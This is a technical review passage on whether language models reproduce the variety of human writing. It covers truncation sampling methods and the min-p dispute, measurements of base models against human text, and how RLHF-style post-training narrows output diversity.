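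The two findings are consistent if the mixture applies at every token of a text. If λ is 0.995 at every step, each legitimate 200-token text gets about 0.995²⁰⁰ = 37% of its true probability. The remaining 63% goes to texts with at least one token from the near-uniform part. The model therefore gives rare bad texts too much probability and rare good texts too little. Longer sequences lose a larger share of their probability, and because they also tend to be rarer, the mixture would produce at least part of the pattern that LeBrun and colleagues found. They conclude that language models tend to spread probability "too uniformly" over possible sequences.

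They also found that networks trained on more varied versions of the artificial language had smaller errors. This gives some support to the assumption that models estimate a distribution better when it has many plausible next words, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their most tenuous assumption.

### Removing the tail

If the surplus lies mostly among improbable tokens, a sampler can remove it by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest, a method called *truncation sampling*. Hewitt and colleagues treat it as an attempt to recover the *support* of the human distribution, the set of words that people would ever write at that point. The cutoff has to exclude bad words without removing legitimate variety.

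The comparison of several rules uses GPT-2 for its examples. The large version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", while thousands of words are reasonable after "The".

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | After "Donald" | After "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable | k words | k words |
| Top-p (nucleus) | The smallest top group with a total probability of at least p | Only "Trump", at p = 0.95 | A wide range |
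| Epsilon | Those with a probability above ε | Several | Too few |
| Eta | Those above the smaller of ε and √ε · e⁻ʰ | Several | A wide range |

Top-k keeps the same number of words whatever the shape of the distribution. Top-p adapts to the shape, but it can drop a word with a probability of several percent because more likely words already add up to p. After "Donald", for example, it may allow only the most likely surname. The epsilon rule avoids this by keeping every word above a fixed probability, but that threshold is too high when the probability is spread over thousands of words.

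Hewitt and colleagues' eta rule lowers the threshold in those cases. In its formula, h is the entropy of the next-token distribution. With ε = 0.0009, √ε is 0.03, so the threshold starts to fall once the distribution is as spread out as an even choice among more than 33 words. When the spread matches an even choice among 10,000 words, the threshold is three in a million.

The support of the human distribution contains what people write, which isn't always what readers accept. When a prompt listed countries with their capitals, top-p sampling allowed only the correct capital, while epsilon and eta sampling allowed other continuations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that top-p may be better for answering questions.

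Their human evaluation used long documents from the large GPT-2. Judges saw the first 35 tokens of a document and the last 70 tokens of two versions, and chose the ending that more plausibly belonged to the same document. With 100 judgments per pairing, they preferred the human ending to top-p's by 56 to 43 and to eta's by 53 to 42, and eta's to top-p's by 53 to 39. A second study with 294 judgments, which allowed ties, also favoured eta over top-p, by 53% to 40% (p = 0.014). This is decent evidence that eta is better than top-p at keeping the end of a long GPT-2 document consistent with its beginning. It doesn't show that truncation improves on ancestral sampling, because the judges saw no ancestral samples.

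The evidence for truncation came from MAUVE, an automatic score computed by sorting human and generated texts into clusters and comparing how often each kind falls into each cluster. For the large GPT-2, ancestral sampling scored 0.845, and all four truncation rules that Hewitt and colleagues tuned scored between 0.922 and 0.936, so truncating at all mattered much more than the choice of rule. However, Kornhardt and colleagues found that MAUVE scores vary with the number of texts and clusters, and that the standard version misses damage near the beginning of a text.

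If a model ranks a bad token above a good one, a rule that cuts the sorted list can't remove the bad token and keep the good one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, show that almost every truncation rule in use works this way, sorting the tokens by probability and keeping everything above some point. An exception is locally typical sampling, which favours tokens about as surprising as the model's entropy predicts and sometimes drops even the most probable one.

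Finlayson and colleagues proved that a high enough threshold removes every token that has zero human probability. If a model gives each token at least 90% of its human probability, the tokens that people write have at least 90% of the model's probability. No other token can then have more than 10%, so a 10% threshold removes them all. But in an open-ended context, that threshold would also remove most of what people write. A 0.1% threshold has the same guarantee only if the model gives every token at least 99.9% of its human probability, which is hard to believe after LeBrun and colleagues' results. The guarantee covers the worst case, where all the surplus probability falls on one token, while Hewitt and colleagues' low thresholds depend on the surplus being spread thinly over many tokens.

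Finlayson and colleagues also tried a method that uses the network's output matrix to find tokens whose probability could be due to the softmax bottleneck. It can drop a token and keep a less probable one. In pilot studies, it did better than thresholds at settings close to greedy decoding.

### Does truncation bring the model closer to people?

Meister and colleagues measured how truncation and temperature scaling changed the next-token distributions of several small models. Stronger adjustments generally raised the cross-entropy in the direction used for training and lowered it in the reverse direction, as expected if they trade recall for precision. Intermediate settings gave the best MAUVE scores.

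The results for total variation distance conflicted. As the adjustments became stronger, the distance to GPT-J, a larger model standing in for human writing, grew, but the distance to real web text generally shrank. Meister and colleagues had no clear explanation. A likely one is that real text has only one observed next token per context. As in the email example, the average distance is then smallest for a model that puts all its probability on the most common choice, so a smaller distance is not evidence of a better match.

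Truncation errors also compound over a text. Suppose a model matched people perfectly and a rule removed words that make up 1% of human choices at each step. About 87% of human 200-token texts would contain at least one of these words, so the sampler could never produce those texts. The total variation distance from people would rise from zero to at least 0.87. Readers might not mind, because the sampler would usually write something equally good. But Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation may stop a model from talking about names and topics that are already rare. So truncation is easier to defend as a way to raise the acceptance rate than as a way to recover the human distribution. Giulianelli and colleagues also found that the choice of decoder had little effect on how well a model matched the variety of human replies.

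### The dispute over min-p

*Min-p* sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) recommends it especially for high temperatures. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts the next word in a sentence that defines a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which a temperature of 3 reduces to 34.4%. Top-p then allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p with a fraction of 0.1 has a threshold of 3.44% and keeps only "light" and "sunlight". At a temperature of 1, min-p has the same weakness as top-p in the "Donald" example. With a fraction of 0.05, the threshold is 4.8%, so min-p removes all the other words, which together have only 4%.

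"Turning Up the Heat: Min-p Sampling for Creative and Coherent LLM Outputs" reported that min-p gave better and more varied text than other samplers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at a temperature of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.7, it scored 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the min-p paper's evidence and rejected its conclusion. They found that the min-p paper had left some scores out of its human evaluation and used the wrong statistical tests. When they reran 12 tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, only one was significant. In a comparison judged by a language model, the min-p paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01 rather than 50.14) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07 rather than 50.43).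 On GSM8K, min-p had no advantage once they tried the same number of settings for every sampler.

A revised version of the min-p paper gives 50.43 for top-p and includes human ratings of plain sampling. In this evaluation, 54 people rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10. At a temperature of 1, plain sampling has two quality scores, 7.55 and 7.96. It has no threshold that could explain the difference, so the gap of 0.41 gives a rough idea of the noise. At temperatures of 1 and 2, min-p scored at most 0.13 higher than plain sampling in quality, and it scored lower in two of the four comparisons. At a temperature of 3, it scored 0.7 to 1.0 higher. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a second human study, which they believe reinforces their findings and their critics believe weakens them.

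Both sides' data are compatible with a benefit at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the data weakly suggest one, but point out that absolute performance is worse there than at ordinary temperatures. They suspect that all samplers do about equally well when tuned equally, but say that confirming this would take more research.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 under plain sampling, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the others lost at most 10. The six fragile models more often ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, as one would expect if odd tokens derail a text. They didn't give more wrong answers.

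Ten of the models also ran with truncation. At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation rule improved the fragile models. On the six sturdier models, no rule clearly beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, though gains of up to 9 points are consistent with the data. At high temperature, then, truncation mostly repairs damage caused by the temperature setting. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a benefit there would point to an error in the model distribution itself. Only Llama-3.1-8B showed a clear benefit at that temperature, of about 11 points on MMLU-Pro with min-p.

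The study tested instruction-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters on tasks with short, checkable answers, so it doesn't show that plain sampling from a base model is safe for long open-ended text. The evidence for truncation is strongest for that kind of text, but it comes mostly from GPT-2.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that samplers can have very different distributions and still be almost equally accurate. At each step, one sampler's set of tokens always contains the other's, so the total variation distance between them is one minus the ratio of the smaller probability kept to the larger. If one keeps 96% and the other 99%, the distance is about 0.03, and it accumulates over a text. For whole texts, the distance between the widest and narrowest of 39 sampler settings was at least 0.998 on every combination of model and task they tested. Yet accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage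 points in the eight pairs of samplers for which they measured it.

Detecting differences that small takes many samples. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that finding a one-point difference takes 8 to 32 samples per question on GSM8K and two other benchmarks, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. La Rosa drew three samples for each of 50 questions per benchmark, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a one-point gain.

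## How closely do base models match the variety of human writing?

By the training argument, a base model should cover most of what people write and also produce some text that nobody would write. Checking this requires several human outputs for the same input, and most datasets have only one. Even ten human stories for a prompt leave the human production distribution largely unknown. Because no two people write the same story, a sample of ten human stories and a sample of ten model stories will have no story in common, and the total variation distance between them will be 1 even if the model is perfect. Researchers have to compare something coarser, such as single words, distances between texts or counts of grammatical features, and they haven't agreed on which.

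Small samples also make identical distributions look different. Suppose 100 words are equally likely to come next in a sentence. If two groups of 20 people drew their answers from this distribution, the two sets of answers would still be about 0.83 apart on average, because few words would appear in both. The distance between model and human samples therefore means little unless it is compared with the distance between two human samples.

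### Four tasks with several human answers

Giulianelli and colleagues compared models with people on four tasks for which datasets have at least five human outputs per input.

| Task | Human outputs | Model | Variety of the model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 10 extra translations of each of 500 sentences | OpusMT | Far too low |
| Text simplification | 10 simplifications of each of 2,000 sentences | Flan-T5-large | Somewhat too low |
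| Story writing | 5 to 92 stories for each of 759 prompts | GPT-2-large | Moderately too high |
| Dialogue | 5 replies in each of 1,028 conversations | DialoGPT-medium | Moderately too high |

The models date from 2019 to 2022, and not all are strictly base models. Flan-T5, for example, was instruction-tuned, and OpusMT was trained only to translate.

The study measured variety using three kinds of distance between pairs of texts. Lexical distance is the share of words or short word sequences in the two texts that have no match in the other. "The talks failed" and "The talks collapsed" contain six words in total, two of which are unmatched, so their distance is 0.33. Syntactic distance is the same calculation applied to parts of speech, and semantic distance compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings. For each input, the researchers separately averaged the distances among up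 to ten human texts and among ten samples from the model. If the model's average is higher, its output is more varied than the human texts.

They also compared the full distributions of distances, using the Wasserstein distance. This averaged below 0.1 for ancestral sampling and most other decoders, with text distances ranging from 0 to 1. A control comparison between two groups of people gave a somewhat lower figure, though dialogue had too few human replies for a control. By these measures the models were fairly close to people, and ancestral sampling matched human variety best on every task except dialogue.

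The match was much worse on some individual inputs. Ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, including "zurückhaltend reagiert" and "reagierten verhalten", while all ten OpusMT samples used "vorsichtig reagiert". This is one of the most severe cases, and ten identical samples don't prove that the model gave other renderings no probability. If their combined probability were about 26%, all ten samples would still use "vorsichtig reagiert" one time in twenty. OpusMT's developers used label smoothing, a change to the training target that earlier work had found to distort samples, so the result may not carry over to other translation models.

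In dialogue, the model's extra variety often came from unsuitable replies. When a speaker had to take a business call, people gave short permissions such as "Sure! Go ahead." One DialoGPT reply was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". The model's replies were more varied than the human ones even though the human replies were probably more varied than usual. Some annotators wrote several replies to the same conversation and could make them different on purpose.

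The story data have the opposite problem, because some of GPT-2's extra variety came from missing information. One prompt asked for stories set in the same world as the other stories in the thread, which the human writers could read but GPT-2 could not.

Giulianelli and colleagues warn that a model could match people on all these statistics while people accept none of its likely outputs. Pairwise distances measure how much a set of texts varies, and bad replies can vary as much as human replies do. In one conversation the distances matched well, but the model's replies to a marriage proposal included "I don't need your love."

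### Larger models and longer texts

Larger base models also seem to vary too much in open-ended writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four model families from 2023 and 2024, with up to 72 billion parameters. The method needs only one human text per input. It compares the model's log loss on human text (the cross-entropy that training minimises) with its entropy, which is its average log loss on its own samples.

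If a model's distribution matches the human one, its entropy equals its log loss on human text. In the email example, the model that writes "Hello" 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33 and a log loss of 1.42, so its output is too predictable. Equal values don't prove a match, because a model that writes "Hello" and "Hi" equally often has an entropy and a log loss of 0.69 however often people use each greeting.

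Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token was well above the log loss on human text, and the gap grew as the text got longer. The log loss stayed flat or fell slightly. Giulianelli and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens, so they would have missed most of this growth.

Increasing model size did little to close the gap in prose. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.13 for stories and Wikipedia, and −0.35 for code. A model ten times as large would have about 74% of the smaller model's gap in prose and 45% in code. In the older families, the gap in prose hardly shrank at all.

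Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which a generator goes wrong after any token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token falls in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For the programming data, α is 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. For the stories, α is about 1.1, which gives −0.10. The chance falls more slowly for the stories because new rare words keep appearing as the corpus grows. These values agree well with the measured exponents, but the comparison covers only three datasets, and the developers of the newer families also changed their training data.

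This account fits the blurred-copy picture, in which a little surplus probability at every token adds up over a text. It also suggests that scaling alone won't soon remove the mismatch in long prose.

### Guessing the next word

Some of these difficulties don't arise with single words, because people often give exactly the same answer. In a *cloze* task, participants see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. The share of participants who give a particular word is its cloze probability.

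*Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used 2,687 beginnings from 55 English passages, each with about 40 human answers for the next word. The average total variation distance from people was 0.64 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.61 for BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters. ChatGPT, which is post-trained, was further away at 0.76. Two groups of people differed by 0.42, which is a lenient standard because each group had only about 20 answers and small groups differ more by chance. To bring GPT-2's distances down to the human level, the researchers had to replace about 60% of its distributions with human ones.

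BLOOM is about 1,400 times as large as that GPT-2, yet it was only 0.03 closer. But it had only 40 samples per context, compared with GPT-2's 1,000, and the extra noise probably inflated its distance. GPT-2 did worst where the context allowed many different next words and much better where the context nearly determined the next word, such as the preposition after a verb. The trends were similar when words were grouped by part of speech or by meaning, so the mismatch wasn't only in the choice between synonyms.

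GPT-2 looked far better on expected calibration error, a common measure that compares the probability of a model's top word with how often that word is correct. When the original passage's word counted as correct, GPT-2's error was 0.02 and the human panel's was 0.14. Ilia and Aziz conclude that the measure is unreliable when several answers are reasonable. The contrast also raises a doubt about cloze data, because GPT-2 learned to predict what authors write, while panel members were guessing. Suppose everyone thinks "hive" has a 40% chance of coming next and "swarm" 30%. If they all give their best guess, the cloze probability of "hive" is 100%.

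A training experiment in *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) gives this doubt some support. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on the same kind of data and tested it on unseen passages. Training on the original text left its distance from people almost unchanged (0.607 before, 0.612 after). Training on all the panel's answers reduced the distance to 0.550, compared with 0.443 between human groups. Groot and colleagues take this as evidence that models need to see several continuations of the same context. However, training on only the panel's most common answer reduced the distance nearly as much, to 0.556. This suggests that most of GPT-2's gain came from learning which word a panel favours, and that the range of answers added little.

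Panels also miss rare words. A word that 1% of people would give has a 67% chance of being absent from 40 answers. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times better than cloze probabilities did on four of six measures, partly because cloze probabilities have low resolution. So when a model and a panel disagree about an unusual word, the panel isn't always the better guide to what readers expect.

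*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison using a larger set of human answers, with at least 100 for each of 3,085 sentence beginnings. It tests Pythia, a family of base models from 2023 that come in many sizes but share the same training data. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The 2.8-billion-parameter model's five most likely tokens included "swarm", "bee" and what were probably the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp".

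Across all sentences, that model's probabilities correlated at 0.49 with the human ones. On average, they were about right for the rarest answers and for those that everyone gave, but too low in between. The model assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that three quarters of people gave. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only words that people had given didn't remove the shortfall. Jacobs and Grobol measured the probability of only the first piece of each word, which can't be less probable than the whole word, so the true shortfall may be larger.

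Part of the mismatch may come from the task. The 160-million-parameter Pythia gave "new" a high probability after "encountering a". An author could well continue that way, but a participant who can give only one word will usually choose one that finishes the sentence. If so, some of the probability that the model didn't give to participants' answers went to reasonable text.

Larger Pythia models generally ranked the human answers better, though the largest in the study had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small today. Model size had less effect on how closely the models matched humans on word meaning. Jacobs and Grobol listed each word's 20 nearest neighbours in meaning, once from human answers and once from a model's. The two lists overlapped by 48.7% for a 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for the largest.

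### Telling human and model text apart

For whole sentences, a guessing game can replace the missing human probabilities. A guesser sees human and model outputs mixed in equal numbers and says which is which. The best possible guesser answers "human" whenever the text is more probable under the human distribution than under the model's. In the email example, people write "Hi" 60% of the time and the model 10%, so the guesser attributes every "Hi" to a person and every "Hello" to the model. It is wrong on 40% of the human emails and 10% of the model's, or 25% overall. For any two distributions, twice the best guesser's error rate equals one minus the total variation distance, so the distance here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

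*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) turned this into a score called HUSE. The best guesser needs only each text's probability under the model and under the human distribution. The model supplies the first. As a substitute for the second, 20 online workers rate how typical the text is. This is closer to asking how often people write something than whether they would accept it. On Reddit sentences, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency. That check works only for sentences short enough to recur, so the ratings are a less certain substitute for longer texts.

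A simple classifier then labels each text as human or model by the majority among its 16 nearest neighbours on the two numbers. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so a score of 1 means that the classifier can't separate the two sources, and 0 means that it always can. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score. The diversity score is 1 + HUSE − quality. It falls when adding the model's probabilities improves the separation, which happens when there are human texts that the model would rarely write.

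| Task and temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Headlines, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reddit replies, 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reddit replies, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

These models date from 2016 to 2018 and are long obsolete, but the way their output changed with temperature is informative. At a temperature of 1, nearly all the mismatch with human writing was in quality rather than variety. One generated headline described two new vaccines as "effective against go-it-alone study says". At 0.7, the headlines were hard to distinguish from human ones by ratings alone, but the model almost never produced less obvious wordings such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office".

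HUSE can make a model look closer to people than it is, because its classifier may miss differences that a better one would find. A high score therefore doesn't establish a match. A low score is evidence of a mismatch, because the total variation distance is at least 1 − HUSE, apart from the noise of using 200 sentences per test. Lowering the temperature for headlines raised this minimum from 0.47 to 0.74, even though raters found the headlines more typical. The lower temperature may be better for an application that shows one headline, but a method that treats many samples as a panel of human writers would lose most of the panel's variety.

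### Grammar and style

Other studies count grammatical features over large collections of text. These counts can reveal systematic habits, but they are a weaker measure of variety for a single input. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a model with one memorised reply per context can still look varied across a corpus if its replies differ between contexts.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compared seven open-weight models with people in five *registers*, varieties of language tied to a situation: spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news. They counted 67 features in 600 texts of about 400 tokens from each source. Their distance, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, rises when texts from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble texts from the other source:

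distance = average similarity within human texts + average similarity within model texts − 2 × average similarity between the two.

Two sets of human texts were rarely more than about 0.0025 apart. In every register, every model's texts were further than that from human texts, even with up to three human examples in the prompt. Which model came closest depended on the register, and larger models weren't consistently closer.

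Compared with people, nearly all the models used longer words, more adjectives before nouns, more nominalisations (such as "development" for "develop") and more present participle clauses (such as "Arriving late, she sat at the back"). They used the past tense less. Most exceptions were in fiction. In conversation, the models also overused constructions such as "the person to whom I spoke". The features generally varied less in the models' texts than in human texts, except in conversation, where they varied more.

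All seven models were instruction-tuned, because base models don't reliably follow the prompts the experiment needed. The results can't be assumed to apply to base models, since *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports that models differ more from people in style after instruction tuning than before. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) likewise describes base models as generally better at continuing human texts in the right style, with narrative style easier to match than some other dimensions.

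Base models can still have too little variety in particular features. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2024) found that six models, identified as base models in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), wrote more sentences of 10 to 30 tokens and fewer long ones than journalists did. Together with the entropy results, this suggests that a base model's word choices can be too unpredictable while its sentence lengths are too uniform, so a single measure of variety can hide errors in opposite directions.

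Comparisons with individual writers need more care. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that 12 journalists differed from one another in grammar more than each differed from a model, and describes the model's text as "averaged". But a perfect model of the whole group would produce the same result when its texts are pooled. If writers vary independently around a common average, the expected squared distance between two of them is twice that between one of them and the average. Testing whether the model has lost variety requires comparing its individual texts with one another, as Giulianelli and colleagues did.

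## What does post-training do to the match?

Training pushes a base model towards producing each text as often as people write it. Post-training usually has a different target. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. They typically assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. They then train the model to produce answers with a high reward. The reward doesn't depend directly on how often people would write the answer.

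### The distribution that post-training aims for

If developers maximised the reward alone, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage of training:

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π is the distribution of the model in training, π_ref is the reference distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this objective is

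π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one step. Written in terms of π*, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model matches the office in the email example, with 60% "Hi" and 40% "Hello", and the reward for "Hello" is higher by 1. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of "Hello" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share from 40% to 83%. At β = 0.1, the share rises above 99.99%.

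Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence about what people prefer. If exp(r/β) equaled the acceptance rate a(y), the result would be the base model's outputs after a randomly chosen reader had checked each one and discarded any they rejected. Training doesn't make the reward take that form, but this case shows how post-training could turn a model of what people write into a model of what people write that readers accept.

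The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio they had in the reference model. In theory, then, post-training should not reduce the variety among equally good answers.

### Why equally good answers lose their variety

In practice it often does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the loss to *typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To model this, *Verbalized Sampling* adds a bonus for text that the base model finds probable:

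r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise.

The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. In the optimum, the bonus becomes exp(α · log π_ref/β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the original π_ref gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If raters favour familiar text at all, γ is above one. For example, suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The third joke's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.05 even if no rater dislikes it.

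The effect is stronger when one idea has many wordings. In the refusal example, the stock sentence has 20% of the probability, and another 60% is spread over a thousand longer refusals. Squaring the probabilities raises the stock sentence's share of all refusals from 25% to 99%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, helpfulness rose with the log-probability per token under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 for one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 for another. This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but it is less clear how much of the preference is bias, since the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised.

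The estimate is also hard to use in the formula, which takes the log-probability of the whole text. If the bonus depends on the average log-probability per token, the exponent for a text of T tokens is only 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.57 for a ten-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. So the measured bias may explain repetitive jokes much better than repetitive essays.

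Narrowing doesn't require a bias, though. Suppose the base model gives two replies equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and at β = 0.1 the first reply gets 98% of the probability, even if every rater would accept either.

The penalty does little to stop this because it averages the divergence over the new model's replies. Dropping one of two equally common replies adds only log 2 = 0.69 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.07 at β = 0.1. In the other direction, the divergence would be infinite. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tested both directions on models trained with *verifiable rewards*, which come from automatic checks of answers to maths or programming problems. Models trained with the usual penalty produced a single style of solution, while those trained with the reversed one produced several. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement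 Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the usual penalty still preserved some of the base model's diversity, though it lowered training accuracy. Without the penalty, diversity kept falling.

Results from training with verifiable rewards also show that raters' tastes can't be the whole explanation. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) cites several findings of reduced diversity in models whose reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some of that reduction is just the removal of wrong answers, but the paper also analyses how probability can become unbalanced between correct lines of reasoning. The exact optimum would leave those in their original proportions, so the imbalance must come from the way training proceeds.

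### Writing the human side of a conversation

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared language models directly with people, both before and after the models were post-trained. It tested seven open-weight base models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. For each conversation, every model wrote the human user's next turn eight times. The conversations came from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of real chats with AI systems (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), dialogues about restaurants and sights in Cambridge (MultiWOZ), and trip planning (DialOp). The base models received only the conversation as plain text, while the post-trained models also received an instruction to continue as the user.

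One test compares a model's perplexity on the human replies with its perplexity on its own samples. This is another form of Cao and colleagues' comparison of log loss and entropy, so the two perplexities should be about equal if the model matches people. Equal perplexities don't prove a match, though.

Another test uses MAUVE, a score based on clustering. Let P be the share of human texts in each cluster and Q the share of model texts. MAUVE mixes the two in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and computes two divergences. KL(P‖R) is large when the model rarely produces texts in clusters where people often write, and KL(Q‖R) is large when the model often produces texts in clusters where people rarely write. Measuring against a mixture keeps both finite. Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)), where c is a constant, and the score is the area under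 the curve through these points. In the email example, with each greeting as a cluster, λ = 0.5 and c = 1, the point is (0.85, 0.88). If the shares are identical, the score is 1.

The results for Reddit include the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many of the eight replies are effectively different in meaning.

| Model | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on its own | MAUVE | Vendi score |
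|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 23.2 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

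The most consistent result is that perplexity on human text was higher after post-training in all 30 comparisons (six pairs with detailed results, on five collections each). Because the human text is the same before and after, the increase in log perplexity measures how much further the model has moved from the distribution of human text. For Qwen3-14B on Reddit, perplexity rose from 13.3 to 86.0, an increase in log perplexity of about 1.9 nats per token.

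Base models' own samples usually had higher perplexity than human text, by a factor of 2.5 for Mistral-Small-24B on WildChat, so Kang and colleagues are generous in describing the two as close to parity. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' evidence that base models vary too much. A base model's higher Vendi score therefore doesn't prove a better match, and there is no human score to compare it with because each conversation has only one human reply.

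The larger base models had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, where post-trained models scored 0.41 to 0.90. The base models did much worse on the other two collections, scoring 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp. MAUVE ignores the context of each reply, so a model that answered every Reddit thread with a human comment from some other thread would score close to 1.

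Kang and colleagues tested whether replies did the right job at the right moment. They used a classifier to label each MultiWOZ turn with *dialogue acts*, such as informing, requesting or thanking, and compared how often sequences of these acts, up to three turns long, occurred with human and with simulated users. For three-turn sequences, the distance from people was 0.33 to 0.35 for base models and 0.31 to 0.41 for post-trained ones, where 0 means identical frequencies. Post-training increased the distance for most models, but both Qwen2.5 models moved slightly closer to people, and their MAUVE scores on MultiWOZ also rose. Two random halves of the human dialogues were closer to each other than any model was to people.

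The trip-planning dialogues show a more visible change. Each user in DialOp has a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating, and reveals them during the conversation. When an assistant opened with a greeting and asked how the user was, the person said they were fine, while a post-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. According to an automatic annotator, people expressed an average of 0.9 preferences per turn, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. Part of the gap is an artefact, because post-trained models copied the list's wording, which the annotator could detect more easily than the base models' paraphrases.

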